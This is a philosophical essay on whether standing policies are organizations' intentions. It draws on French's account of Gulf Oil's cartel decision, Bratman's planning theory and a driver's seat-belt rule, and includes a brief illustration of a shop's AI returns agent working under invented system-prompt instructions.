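# Standing policies as the intentions of organizations

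## What it means to call a policy an intention

A standing policy is a commitment to act in a certain way whenever a given kind of situation arises. Organizations have policies on hiring, purchasing, safety and complaints, usually in writing, and outsiders often take them as evidence of what the organization means to do. Philosophers of action use "intention" to mean a state that settles what an agent will do and guides its later reasoning and conduct. Peter French used corporate policy to explain how a corporation can act intentionally, and Michael Bratman argued that a person's policies are themselves intentions with general content. The connection between policy and intention now also applies to AI systems, because some businesses let them make decisions under written instructions that read much like company policy.

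Suppose a card beside the till in a kitchenware shop says that the shop refunds any unused item returned within thirty days with a receipt. On the morning the shop first opens, nobody has bought anything, and the owner has made no decision about any particular customer or item. But she has already decided how the shop will treat a whole class of people she has never met, and her clerk will not need to ask her about each one. Whether this general decision counts as an intention on the shop's part depends on what else the word covers.

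### Acting, intending and having a policy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses of the word: a person intends to do something later, does one thing with the intention of achieving another, or does something intentionally. When the shop's clerk hands a customer £24 for an unused saucepan, she acts intentionally, and she may do it with the intention of keeping the customer. If the owner promised that customer by phone the night before that the shop would take the pan back, the owner already intended a particular future act. The card by the till differs from all of these because it mentions no person, date or sum, and it applies again each time someone turns up with an unused item and a receipt.

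In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each, and knows that the machines are linked so that she cannot hit both. She hits the first target through skill, in the way she was trying to, and so hits it intentionally. But she was trying just as hard to hit the other target, so if she intended one hit, she intended both. It would be irrational to intend two things she knew could not both happen, yet her strategy was sensible, so Bratman concludes that she intended neither. On his view, a person who does something intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that thing. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states, because Bratman then needs some lesser state of aiming to describe the player.

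A simpler case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the same conclusion. A man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, though he never intended to harm them. Similarly, we can't infer an organization's policy just from what it does intentionally. The owner knows that the refund rule will fill the stockroom with opened boxes, but filling the stockroom is not her policy.

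A person can also intend to do something without yet acting, such as intending to review a book before opening it. Some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, resist treating such an intention as a separate mental state. They say that a person who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little progress they have made. This view is hard to apply to conditional intentions, such as the intention to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio, because it is unclear what action is under way. The refund rule is also conditional. Bratman's treatment is easier to apply because he counts a conditional intention as realized if its condition never holds. A shop that gets no returns all month has not failed to carry out its policy, and a shop can have the policy on opening day before any customers arrive.

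A policy is more than a single conditional intention because it covers an open-ended series of occasions. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes a policy as "a general intention, a personal rule". His example is a diner's rule of having one glass of wine.

### Forecasts, wishes, habits and laws

Suppose the shop's accountant writes down that the shop will refund unused pans within thirty days. The accountant is making a prediction, even though the words could match the card exactly. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells Anscombe's example of the difference. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and lists what goes in. If the basket and a list disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Anscombe says of the shopper's kind of error that "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance"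 (quoted in the 2014 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). So when a clerk turns away a customer with a receipt on day ten, the accountant needs to revise the prediction, while the owner needs to correct the clerk and perhaps call the customer back.

Policies, unlike wishes, are supposed to be consistent with one another. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but Bratman points out that it would be irrational to *intend* both. The owner may likewise wish to please every customer and never lose a sale. But if she keeps the refund card up and also tells her staff to refuse all refunds on sale items, someone will have to choose between the two policies the first time a customer returns an unused sale pan. Real organizations do have clashing policies, but people inside them have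 reason to treat the clash as a fault and fix it, whereas nobody has to fix conflicting wishes.

A habit is something people do regularly, whether or not anyone decided on it. The clerk may always count out refunds in coins before notes, but if she stops, she hasn't made a mistake and no one will correct her. A habit also takes repetition to form, while the shop had its refund policy before its first sale. Over time, a habit may become a policy without anyone writing it down, for example if colleagues start teaching new staff to count coins first and object when they don't.

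Some of the rules a shop follows come from outside it. The UK government's guidance page *Accepting returns and giving refunds* explains that a shop need not refund someone who saw and bought a sound pan in person and then changed their mind. If the shop sells the same pan online, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to cancel without giving a reason, and another 14 to send it back, after which the seller has 14 days to repay. The owner chose the policy on the card at the till, but the law gives the online buyer the right to cancel, and she cannot withdraw it. In Ireland, *Changing your mind*, from the national consumer authority (CCPC), calls the in-store offer "a shop policy and a gesture of goodwill, not a legal requirement". A specimen notice from Business Companion, a guidance site for traders, separates the two, with the customer's legal rights under one heading and "Our policy"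 under another.

Stores in New York City may set their own refund terms, including no refunds, as long as they post them. A store that posts nothing breaks the law and must accept returns within thirty days of purchase, subject to conditions. Two neighbouring stores might both take back a kettle on day 29, one because its owner decided on thirty days and the other because its owner never put up a sign, and a customer could not tell the difference. An owner can also adopt an outside rule by training staff in it and planning her cash around it. The store then has a policy, even though the law supplied its content. Where a rule came from does not by itself determine whether an organization has adopted it.

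### Two accounts of intention

On the desire-belief account, people act intentionally when they act because of a suitable desire and belief. Donald Davidson gave the best-known version in 1963. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an agent favours actions with some feature and believes that this action has that feature. The clerk refunds the saucepan because she wants to keep customers and believes that a refund will keep this one. On this view, her intention is nothing more than that desire and belief, and stating it redescribes what she did in terms of them. Davidson later came to think that this left out intentions for the future, where there may be no action yet to redescribe, and he recast intention as an unconditional judgment that an action is desirable. Some philosophers still defend a reduction to desire and belief. For them, the shop's policy on opening day would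 have to be something like a wish for goodwill plus a belief that refunds produce it.

In Bratman's planning theory (1987), intentions are elements of plans, which are typically partial and filled in as the time for action approaches. Intentions have their own roles in reasoning and their own norms. The owner who intends to give refunds has stopped weighing whether to give them and moves on to what they require, such as enough cash in the till. She should rule out options that would make refunds impossible, and she should not reconsider each time a customer annoys her. These norms require coherence between means and ends, consistency, and some stability over time, so that people can coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, describes a view of this general kind as dominant among philosophers. Critics such as Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny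 regard the special norms as a myth and think the only reasons involved are the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another.

Both accounts were built for individual people, not for organizations such as a shop. The planning theory is still easier to test on a shop, because it describes intention largely by what an intention does. An investigator can check whether the card settles what clerks do, whether the owner arranges stock and cash around it, and whether it stays in force through a bad week. It is harder to check whether a shop *wants* anything. This practical advantage does not prove that organizations have intentions. At the end of his 2005 essay, Bratman left open whether his arguments about sticking to a personal rule extend to "a shared policy of a group or institution". He has since used the term "institutional intention" for an intention of an institution that results from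 its accepted procedures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of people in a park who run to a shelter when it rains, and of dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle explains this by intentions in each dancer's mind, without a group mind. His explanation suits a dance troupe better than a shop's paid staff, who may not share the shop's aims. The same entry shows that belonging to a larger body need not involve sharing its aims, using the example of a graduate student whose physics funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race, but who cares only about a career and a mortgage. A clerk who gives refunds because she is following the instructions on a card, without thinking about the owner's purpose, is in much the same position. If the shop has an intention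 here, it cannot depend on her sharing that purpose, and the policy is the obvious place to look for it.

### When an AI model reads the policy

Now suppose the owner replaces her clerk with software. An AI model of the relevant kind is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is such a model set up to pursue tasks over many steps, using tools: it might read a customer's message, look up the receipt, compare dates and issue the payment. The system prompt is the standing text that an operator gives the model before it handles any request, and customers usually never see it. An invented one for the shop might run:

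> You answer customers of a kitchenware shop.
>
> Refund any unused item within thirty days of purchase if the customer has a receipt.
>
> If a customer disputes a refusal, pass the case to the manager.

A role specification is the part of an agent's instructions that states its position, tasks and limits. It may form part of the system prompt. Another invented example:

> The returns agent reports to the manager, checks receipts, decides on refunds and records each decision. The agent may not give a refund above £100 without the manager's approval.

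In an AI-run organization, AI agents make most operating decisions. One agent might set prices while another orders stock and a third handles returns. "The manager" in the examples above might also be an agent. People may still own the business and write the instructions.

The refund rule on the card and the one in the system prompt are nearly word for word the same, but they don't necessarily have the same standing. The owner may regard the prompt as a machine setting, like the temperature on a fridge, or as the current statement of her shop's policy. Whether the model intends to give refunds is a separate question from whether the shop does. The example of the clerk who was thinking about lunch showed that a shop and whoever applies its policy can differ in what they intend.

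### Ownership and departure

Evidence that a policy is the organization's own intention can come from the owner's adoption of it or from its use by the people or agents who make decisions. The two usually go together, but an owner can post a rule that nobody follows, and staff can follow a rule that no owner approved. Judging whether a policy is the organization's intention therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

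What does a departure from the policy show? A refused refund on day ten, or a refund granted on day forty, looks like evidence against the claim that the shop intends what the card promises. How strong the evidence is depends on what happened:

- An exception is a case in which a policy is set aside for a reason while it stays in force. The manager refunds a customer on day forty because she was in hospital on day thirty.
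- A breach is conduct that a policy in force rules out and that no exception covers, as when the clerk refuses a valid return because he dislikes the customer.
- A revision is a change to the policy by someone entitled to make it. The owner shortens the period to 14 days and replaces the card.
- A dead letter is a policy that stays on paper but no longer guides decisions or draws correction when ignored. The card hangs there, clerks refuse everyone, and the owner shrugs.

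Only the dead letter suggests that the shop no longer has the intention. A clerk's breach is compatible with the intention and in a sense presupposes it, since otherwise the clerk would have nothing to breach.

Blame turns on these differences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* reports French's distinction between aggregates, such as a crowd at an accident, and conglomerates, which have procedures for making decisions. Blame for what a crowd does falls on its members, while French holds that a conglomerate can bear blame that does not reduce to theirs. Individualists reject this and hold that only human beings can be morally responsible. Even someone who sides with French needs to know whether a wrongful refusal carried out the shop's policy or went against it before deciding how much of the blame belongs to the shop and how much to the clerk. (Whether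 the shop owes the customer her money is a further, legal matter.)

Whether a policy is an intention also affects what people can predict from it. A customer buying a pan as a wedding present wants to know what will happen if the couple already have one. If the refund policy on the card expresses an intention that the shop acts on, she can rely on it even in the shop's first week, when there are no past refunds to check. If the shop doesn't follow the policy, she should ask other customers instead.

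How to correct a mistake depends on its cause. The owner can talk to a clerk who broke the rule, but talking to him will not help if he followed a card that she forgot to update. With an AI agent, a refusal on day ten might come from a wrong number in the system prompt, an edit that nobody authorized, or a model that failed to apply a correct instruction. Rewriting the sentence about thirty days would fix a wrong number but not a model's failure to apply the right one.

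## Gulf Oil and the uranium cartel: French on corporate policy

Peter French set out his account of corporate intention in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, a 1979 article in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. He used Davidson's version of the desire-belief account to argue that a company can be accountable for what it does, apart from the people who work for it. Goto (後藤), in *会社道徳主体性（corporate moral agency）をめぐる論争*, a Japanese study of the dispute that followed, identifies two conditions that French sets for holding anyone accountable. The event must result from something they did, and they must have done it intentionally. A company has no body to act with and appears to have no reasons of its own, so French had to explain how it could meet either condition.

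French's explanation rests on the corporate internal decision structure, which he thinks every company has. It consists of a chart showing who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. Some rules concern procedure, such as who must vote and who must approve the result, while others concern whether the decision fits the company's basic policy. French calls the chart the grammar of corporate decisions and the rules their logic. *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture slides on the article, illustrates this with chess, where the names of the pieces are the grammar and the rules for moving them are the logic. An observer who sees a hand pushing a piece of wood needs both to recognize that White has castled.

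### Three executives vote

In French's example, three executives of the Gulf Oil Corporation, whom he calls X, Y and Z, have to decide whether Gulf will join a world uranium cartel. They have many papers from more junior staff, including factual reports, contingency plans, financial estimates and legal opinions. Each paper has passed through the company's decision structure, where colleagues have added to it and departments have taken positions on it, so if one author slanted a report for private reasons, little of the slant is likely to survive. X, Y and Z then vote to join.

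French invented the meeting but not the cartel. Infante, a US magistrate in a later lawsuit between Gulf and Exxon, described an international cartel that controlled prices and divided up markets from 1971 to 1975. Exxon was asking the court to penalize Gulf for failing to hand over about 14,000 documents about the cartel, which a Gulf subsidiary held in Canada. Anyone applying French's account to the real events would need such documents and would also have to find out whether the parent company or the subsidiary made the decision. French avoids both difficulties by stipulating who decided and what information they had.

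Gulf's rules authorize these three people to settle this kind of matter by a vote. French therefore thinks that the same event can be correctly described both as X, Y and Z voting yes and as Gulf deciding to join the cartel. According to Goto, French claims that the executives' act and Gulf's act have the same effect, because the three can't all vote to join and thereby keep Gulf out. French also claims that neither act causes the other, since they are one event under two descriptions. But the acts have different "causal ancestors", by which French means that X's reasons for voting yes need not be Gulf's reasons for joining.

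The argument so far shows only that Gulf made a decision. French appeals to policy to show that Gulf acted intentionally. He says that if a corporate act is "consistent with, an instantiation or an implementation of" established policy, we may properly describe it as done for corporate reasons or, in Davidson's terms, as caused by a corporate desire together with a corporate belief. Gulf has a settled policy of increasing its profits, and joining the cartel fits that policy, so Gulf joined intentionally.

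### Why a bribe makes no difference

Suppose X votes yes because of a bribe, Y as a favour to a friend, and Z for no reason at all. French holds that Gulf's reason for joining the cartel is still the one its policy provides, namely higher profits, even if the voters' own reasons run against company policy. The bribe explains X's vote, but French thinks that what Gulf was trying to achieve explains why Gulf joined.

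This depends on a point about intentional action that Davidson made with an example from *Hamlet*. Hamlet stabs the man hiding behind a curtain in his mother's room, thinking he is the king, but the man is Polonius. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though these are the same act. Whether an act is intentional therefore depends on how we describe it.

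The vote works in the same way. X did it intentionally under the description "earning the bribe", but Gulf did not, and may know nothing about the money. Gulf did it intentionally under the description "joining the cartel to raise profits", even though X may not care about Gulf's profits. We can then blame both X for taking the money and Gulf for fixing prices. French's account seems right on this point, because Gulf's customers would hardly conclude that the price-fixing had been X's private affair if investigators discovered the bribe.

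But if Gulf's reason for joining the cartel need not be in the head of anyone who voted, it must be possible to find it elsewhere. French looks in the company's charter, its annual reports and the precedents set by its past decisions. Statements that senior people make for the company differ in kind as evidence. In Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout*, Gulf's chairman, Jerry McAfee, says sarcastically that a company trying to escape its contracts to supply uranium had "badly misjudged the market". McAfee was at the top of Gulf's organization chart, but nobody at Gulf had to approve the remark or act on it, so it is weak evidence of Gulf's policy.

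### What the policy contributes

The shop clerk gives a refund because she wants to keep a customer and believes the refund will do it. French uses policy to fill the role of this desire and belief at Gulf. A policy of increasing profits resembles a desire for higher profits, but no general policy contains the belief that this particular cartel will raise them. If Gulf holds that belief, it must come from the reports that staff prepared for the vote. French doesn't assign the desire and the belief to separate sources in this way. He says only that Gulf's reason can be any combination of desire and belief that is consistent with its basic policy.

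In 1979, French treats policy as motivating an intentional act, much as thirst motivates drinking a glass of water. He does not yet say that a policy is itself an intention. The difference matters because a desire can leave entirely open what to do. A thirsty person still has to choose between water and tea, and someone who wants more money has many more options.

Gulf's executives could have refused to join the cartel and sold more uranium by slightly undercutting its members. They could have reported it to the antitrust authorities, hoping that the fines would weaken their competitors, or sold Gulf's mines while the price was high. Someone at Gulf could have argued plausibly that any of these would be profitable. If consistency with policy is enough to make an act intentional, then Gulf would have acted intentionally, and for the same reason, whichever way the vote had gone. The policy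 can't explain why Gulf joined the cartel rather than informing on it, because informing would have fit the policy just as well. The policy rules out very little, since even giving uranium away might pass as a way of winning future customers.

The bribery case is also a bigger problem on this weak reading. Suppose that staff advise against joining in every report, because the likely fines are larger than the likely gains, but somebody has bribed all three executives, and they vote to join. Joining is still the sort of thing a company might do for profit, so it is consistent with the policy. We would then have to accept the very implausible claim that Gulf joined to make money, although nobody at any level of the company thought that joining would make money.

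French's phrase also contains a stronger idea, that the act *implements* the policy. When the clerk hands back £24 for an unused saucepan, she implements the card by the till. When she sells the same customer a lid at full price, her act is consistent with the card only because the card has no rule about lids. Gulf's decision implements the profit policy only if the policy helped bring the decision about. Perhaps the policy led staff to estimate the effect on profits, the estimates reached the people voting, and a colleague would have objected to a plan that was sure to lose money. In the case with three bribed executives and many negative reports, Gulf still decided to join, because the vote followed the authorized procedure, but it did not join for the sake of profit. French can accept this result, since he already separates the procedure that makes a decision Gulf's from the policy that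 gives Gulf its reason.

The two ideas are easy to confuse. The *Corporate Moral Agency* slides quote French's phrase as "consistent with the implementation of established corporate policy", which could mean either. When he restated the argument in his book *Corporate Ethics* (1995), French spoke only of an employee's action being an implementation of policy. This version is better, but it makes the thoughts of people at Gulf matter again, which the bribery example was supposed to prevent. It doesn't make every individual's thoughts matter, though. If only X took a bribe, then Y, Z and dozens of people who worked on the reports may still have been applying the policy. It is vague how many of them must be applying it for the decision to count as implementing it, and French offers no rule.

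Schäckermann (2006), in *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency*, describes two contrasting decisions. In the first, a board learns that profits are below budget and asks for a report on the causes. The report proposes laying off workers to pay for a new machine. After the company negotiates with the workers and their union, the board considers the effects on the company's reputation and on the morale of the remaining workers, then votes for the layoffs. An outsider could follow the aim of restoring profits through the minutes. In the second, a production manager tells a supervisor to skip maintenance on a machine so that the factory can meet its target, without consulting anyone or putting the decision on record.

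Both decisions are consistent with a policy of increasing profits. Schäckermann holds the company responsible for both, partly because a properly run company has budgets, control reports and whistle-blowing procedures that should catch a manager who overrides the rules. This is a good argument that the company was at fault if it failed to catch him, but it doesn't by itself show that the company *meant* the machine to go without maintenance. For that we would want to know whether the policy was to meet the target by any means, for example because managers lost their bonuses for missing targets but never for skipping maintenance.

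### Violated policies

French also says that a company's decisions count as its own only if its basic policy informs them. In support he quotes G. C. Buzby of the Chilton Company, who called this policy the "basic belief of the corporation" and held that once people sidestep or violate a policy, it is no longer the company's policy. Taken literally, this has the odd result that any breach ends the policy. If a clerk in the kitchenware shop turned away a valid return on day ten, he would abolish the refund policy, and the owner would have no grounds for correcting him because the policy would no longer exist.

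Buzby's remark makes more sense as a warning to managers. A company that lets its staff ignore a policy year after year will eventually no longer have that policy, even if it is still in the handbook. But a policy can survive many violations before that happens.

John Danley raised a related problem in "The Case for Anthropological Bigotry", a 1980 reply to French. According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, a second set of lecture slides under the same title, he argued that if the decision structure, including the charter, defines which acts are corporate acts, a corporation could never act illegally. Charters commonly allow a company to carry on lawful business only. If price-fixing is unlawful, Gulf's charter does not cover it, so it is not Gulf's act. Gulf would not have joined the cartel; only X, Y and Z would have. This would be a bad result for French, who wrote his own article to make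 it possible to hold companies responsible in cases like this one.

Buzby's remark and Danley's objection both imply that a company can never break its own policies. If Buzby is right, a company that departs from a policy no longer has that policy. If Danley has read French correctly, an act that departs from company policy is not the company's act.

French could begin his reply by distinguishing procedure from policy. X, Y and Z held an authorized vote, so Gulf decided to join the cartel, whether or not the decision respected the charter. This shows how Gulf can act illegally, but it answers only half of the objection. If Gulf's policy is always to obey the law, it seems that Gulf can never break the law intentionally.

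A better answer is that companies have more than one policy. Gulf can have a policy of increasing profits and another of obeying competition law. Joining the cartel implements the first and breaches the second, so Gulf acts for a corporate reason while breaking a corporate rule. People often do the same, as when someone who has sworn off cake eats a slice at a party, intentionally and for an obvious reason. But this answer works only if French uses the stronger reading. If an act had to be consistent with all of a company's policies to be intentional, a company could never intentionally breach any of them.

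This does not answer another of Danley's arguments. He points out that official decision structures don't reflect how companies really make decisions. French could redraw the structure to include the informal phone calls and the deputy whom everybody actually obeys. But then it would only record what happens, and we could no longer use it to judge which acts are the company's and which are somebody exceeding their authority.

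Nishimoto (西本) (2021), in *企業の道徳的行為者性をめぐる企業の意図の問題*, another Japanese study of the debate, points to a 1995 passage that helps French here. In it, French says that the decision structure is prescriptive as well as descriptive: it lays down how people in the company should decide. Rules can do this even if not everybody follows them. If the production manager's boss finds out about the skipped maintenance, she can point to the maintenance schedule and tell him that he had no business overriding it. The schedule didn't describe what happened that week, but people in the company still judged what happened by it. The rules that people in the company hold each other to are therefore something between an organization chart that everyone ignores and a bare record of who phoned whom. It is hard to say how far practice can drift from these rules before people stop holding each other to them, and the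 claim that the structure is prescriptive doesn't settle the question.

French's earlier book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) contains some material for an answer. One chapter is devoted to a "principle of responsive adjustment", which French discusses in connection with the crash of an airliner on Mount Erebus. Roughly, when people have contributed to a bad outcome without intending it, we expect them to change their behavior, and if they don't, we can blame them more for the earlier outcome. The same idea applies to a violated policy. If Gulf discovers a secret price agreement and withdraws from it, we have reason to think that its policy of obeying the law was still in force. If Gulf instead promotes the people who made the agreement, we have reason to doubt that it was.

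Danley thought that "intend" means something different when we apply it to a company, and that in this looser sense plants, animals and chess computers would have intentions too. Instead of trying to improve French's account, he compared a company to a machine and blamed the people who design and operate it. The dispute over whether something without a mind can have intentions is separate from the one about policy.

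### A changed policy or a new company

French anticipates the objection that policies merely record what the present directors want, which would make the company's reasons simply theirs. He replies that founders with different interests have to settle on aims that none of them would have chosen alone, and that basic policies generally stay the same while directors come and go. The policies that companies do change are usually minor, he says, and a radical change of policy makes a new corporation. He cites the incorporation law of states such as Delaware, under which a company can use only the powers that its charter or the general law gives it.

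The law he cites limits what a company may do, but it doesn't follow that the company ceases to exist when its purposes change. A company can amend its charter and remain the same company in law, with the same debts. Suppose Gulf had sold its wells and mines in 1976 and gone into running hospitals. Even after so large a change of policy, the people it had overcharged for uranium would still have had a claim against Gulf, and Gulf could not have answered that the cartel member no longer existed. Otherwise, a guilty company could escape liability by changing its line of business. A company's contracts and liabilities continue when its policies change. Goto observes that they also continue when its members change, and treats this as a reason to regard corporate action as something over and above the members' actions.

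Perhaps French meant that a radical change of policy makes a new company only in the loose sense in which someone who gives up drinking becomes a different person, though they still owe their old debts. That might well be true, but French doesn't need the claim. To answer the objection about directors, he needs only to show that the company's policy can differ from what its present directors want, as it can when a director privately dislikes a policy but has to win a vote to change it.

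Goto also asks who forms the corporate intention. If Gulf's aim of raising profits is neither the sum of its members' aims nor the aim of its top managers, we need to explain how Gulf came to have it. French's remark about founders with different interests is the start of an explanation. But it describes a kind of compromise, and people can reach a compromise without creating a new party who wants what they agreed on.

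### From desires to plans

Goto recounts that by the mid-1990s French had stopped calling companies moral "persons", because the word had caused too much confusion, and had begun calling them "actors" instead. He had also given up the desire-belief account of intention in his 1979 theory, which had helped the people who said that companies intend nothing. He argued in *Corporate Ethics* that if an intention is only a desire and a belief, then corporate intentions are either a figure of speech or the intentions of the human beings who have the desires and beliefs.

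French replaced it with Bratman's planning theory, in which intentions are parts of plans. In *Integrity, Intentions, and Corporations* (1996), he describes intentional action as planned action, and planning as committing oneself to later action. Most of what goes on at a company's headquarters is planning, so on this view companies are unusually clear examples of things that intend. French could now look for a company's intentions in its budgets and procedures without first finding its desires.

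Nishimoto retells French's example from the 1995 book. French received a letter from the credit department of a car company in Buffalo, New York. According to the letter, he owed part of the previous year's property tax on a car he had leased from the company, and he was to pay or contact the employee who had signed it. He thought this was a mistake and called. The employee told him that the company's records showed the debt, and she repeated this each time he asked, until they worked out a solution. French holds that the company, not the employee, intended to collect the tax. She intentionally signed a letter, and under the company's decision structure her signing it was the company's demand for payment.

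The car company is a more convincing example than Gulf. Its procedure for chasing late payments specifies what the credit department should do when a customer's account is short, whereas a policy of increasing profits gives Gulf's executives almost no guidance about uranium. The planning theory explains why this difference matters. Bratman noted in 1984 that people sometimes have to settle on one of several conflicting options when their desires and beliefs make each equally attractive. Gulf's executives were in much the same position before the vote. Wanting profits left them free to join the cartel, undercut it or report it, and the vote settled which they would do. We should therefore look for Gulf's intention in the decision to join, and in any policy definite enough to settle such questions, because the wish to make money is too general to be an intention of that kind.

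The change also makes it easier to describe violations of policy. A plan can be in force while somebody fails to carry it out, so we are no longer tempted to agree with Buzby that a violated policy has ceased to exist. A company can also intend something before doing it. For example, Gulf might decide in March to join the cartel in June and arrange its contracts accordingly in the meantime. In 1979, French had concentrated on the intention in an act already under way and had little to say about intentions formed in advance.

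Even in 1996, French did not quite say that a policy is an intention. He wrote that a company's plans and policies provide the reasons for what it does, which is close to the role he had given them in 1979. It is also doubtful how much Bratman's theory supports him. Goto points out that Bratman never meant plans to replace desires and beliefs as reasons for action. Plans set the problems and rule out some options, but the planner still weighs the rest by what she wants and believes. Nishimoto adds that in 1987 Bratman was writing about states of mind, so it is not obvious that his theory applies to companies at all. French could reply that Gulf weighs its options in the written estimates and recommendations that reached X, Y and Z. But he would then have to explain why an estimate in one of those reports counts as Gulf's belief when the analyst who wrote it may not believe it.

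## A driver's seat-belt rule: Bratman on policies as general intentions

French took his later account of corporate intention from Bratman's planning theory, which describes individuals. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and "Intention and Personal Policies" (1989), Bratman applied the theory to policies as well as single plans. One of his examples is a driver with a policy of buckling up. She is an easier case than Gulf Oil because the same person adopts the policy, applies it and sometimes ignores it.

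### A general intention

Suppose a driver decides to fasten her seat belt whenever she drives. If she had decided only to fasten it on Monday's trip to the dentist, she would have had an ordinary intention about one future act. Her policy is the same kind of mental state, but it covers Monday's trip along with thousands of others that she hasn't planned and mostly can't foresee. It counts as an intention because, as with an intention about a single act, she has settled the matter, can make other plans on the assumption that she will wear a belt, and need not decide again in the car.

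English can already express intentions with this sort of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I intend that I walk home" can only describe a general practice of getting home on foot, whereas "I intend to walk home" may be about tonight.

Policies differ in what triggers them. Some apply at regular times, such as checking the tyres on the first of each month. Others, like buckling up, depend on a circumstance that may arise five times in a day or not at all for weeks. The driver can put the tyre checks in her diary and see well ahead that she will be abroad for the one in May. She can't schedule buckling up in this way, so she has to notice each time that she is about to drive.

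On Monday she gets into the car. Because she has the policy and sees that she is about to drive, she forms the intention to fasten her belt now. She doesn't weigh the discomfort of the belt against the chance of a crash, although she may have done so on Sunday. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), a paper on the logic of intention, describes how an agent avoids a complex calculation for each new decision problem by applying one policy to similar problems at different times. The step from the policy to the particular intention is short, but she can still go wrong by failing to recognize that the policy covers this trip or by seeing a reason to set it aside.

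### Why nobody can list the exceptions

We can write the policy as "whenever C, do A, unless D". C is driving, A is fastening the belt, and D stands for the circumstances in which the driver may leave it off. Suppose a parked car catches fire beside a house and she jumps in to move it a few metres. It would be foolish to stop and buckle up, and she may need to get out fast. If she leaves the belt off, she blocks the policy's application to this one drive but keeps the policy.

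She could add burning cars to D, and then frozen lakes, where a driver may have to escape from a sinking car. But to complete the list she would have to imagine every situation in advance, and the policy was supposed to save her that work. The exceptions also have exceptions. If the burning car is at the top of a steep hill and its brakes are failing, she should buckle up after all. She might end the list with "or any other emergency", but then she has to judge in each situation whether it counts as an emergency.

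D also can't be too broad. If it means "unless leaving it off seems better this time", the policy no longer settles anything, because she would have to compare the two options on every trip. A burning car can justify an exception because it involves something important she wasn't considering when she adopted the policy, but a creased shirt can't, because she knew on Sunday that belts crease shirts. This is only a rough guide, and sensible drivers will disagree about cases such as reversing out of a garage.

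### A five-part test

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people bother with intentions for the future when they could cross each bridge as they come to it. He gives two answers. Deliberation takes time and other resources, which people may not have when they need to act. People also need to coordinate, both with each other and among their own activities. Intentions can help with this only if they play certain roles in a person's reasoning and conduct. Those roles give us a test of whether the driver really has a seat-belt policy:

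- She treats the matter as settled, and so doesn't weigh up seat belts afresh on each trip.
- The policy rules out conflicting options. If a friend offers to lend her a van with no belts, she doesn't consider it.
- It prompts her to reason about means, such as where to find a van that has belts.
- It resists reconsideration without being immune to it.
- It controls her conduct. When she sees that she is about to drive, she normally fastens the belt or at least tries to.

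Bratman describes a network of roles and norms, so we should not treat the list as a strict definition. A policy may fit four of the points well and the fifth poorly.

Bratman's example shows how the second and third work together. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which leaves him with the problem of getting from his hotel to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

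These two roles also help distinguish a policy from a habit. Suppose the seat belt in a hired car is stuck. A driver who buckles up purely from habit reaches for it and drives off when it won't move. But a driver with a policy has a problem to solve, so she asks the hire firm for another car.

Intentions are also subject to norms of consistency, of which Bratman defined two grades in 1984. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if she could combine them in a plan that doesn't contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if she could also carry out the whole plan with her beliefs being true. Suppose the driver has one policy of always answering when her son's school rings and another of never touching her phone while driving. These are weakly consistent, because she could follow both if the school never rang during a drive. But she believes that sooner or later it will, so they are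 not strongly consistent. She has reason to fix this before it happens, for example by changing the first policy to let her pull over and ring back.

The other main norm, means-end coherence, requires her to fill in her plans with means as the need arises. She doesn't have to know in January how she will wear a belt in a car she might hire in June. But if the hire firm tells her in May that the belt is broken, she can't keep both her policy and her plan to drive that car while doing nothing about the belt.

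### When to think again

Davidson compared an intention for the future to an interim report, which gives a judgment based on what the person now knows. Bratman thinks this comparison makes us overlook the drawbacks of reopening a question. Someone has to reconsider if she learns that she can't do what she intended, but not if she merely discovers another reason in favour of it. The difficult cases fall in between, as when a man who has chosen a play over a piano concert arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. He can afford them, but he might have chosen the concert if he had known.

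Reconsidering is worthwhile only if he would gain more by switching to the better option than he would lose by stopping to reconsider, including through any disruption to his other plans. It can therefore be reasonable for him to see the play even though he would reasonably have chosen the concert if he had reconsidered.

He usually can't work out G without doing the thinking he is trying to avoid. Bratman therefore assesses people's general habits of reconsidering. If a person's habit serves her rational desires well enough over the long run, it is reasonable for her not to reconsider when the habit leads her to carry on. A driver who reconsiders the seat-belt rule after reading new safety research, but not because of a creased shirt, probably has a good habit.

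Bratman limits this argument to people who carry on without deliberating about whether to reconsider. Someone who has thought again and found a better option needs a reason to stick with her plan beyond the fact that it is hers. He conjectures, though, that a less restricted approach might suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources.

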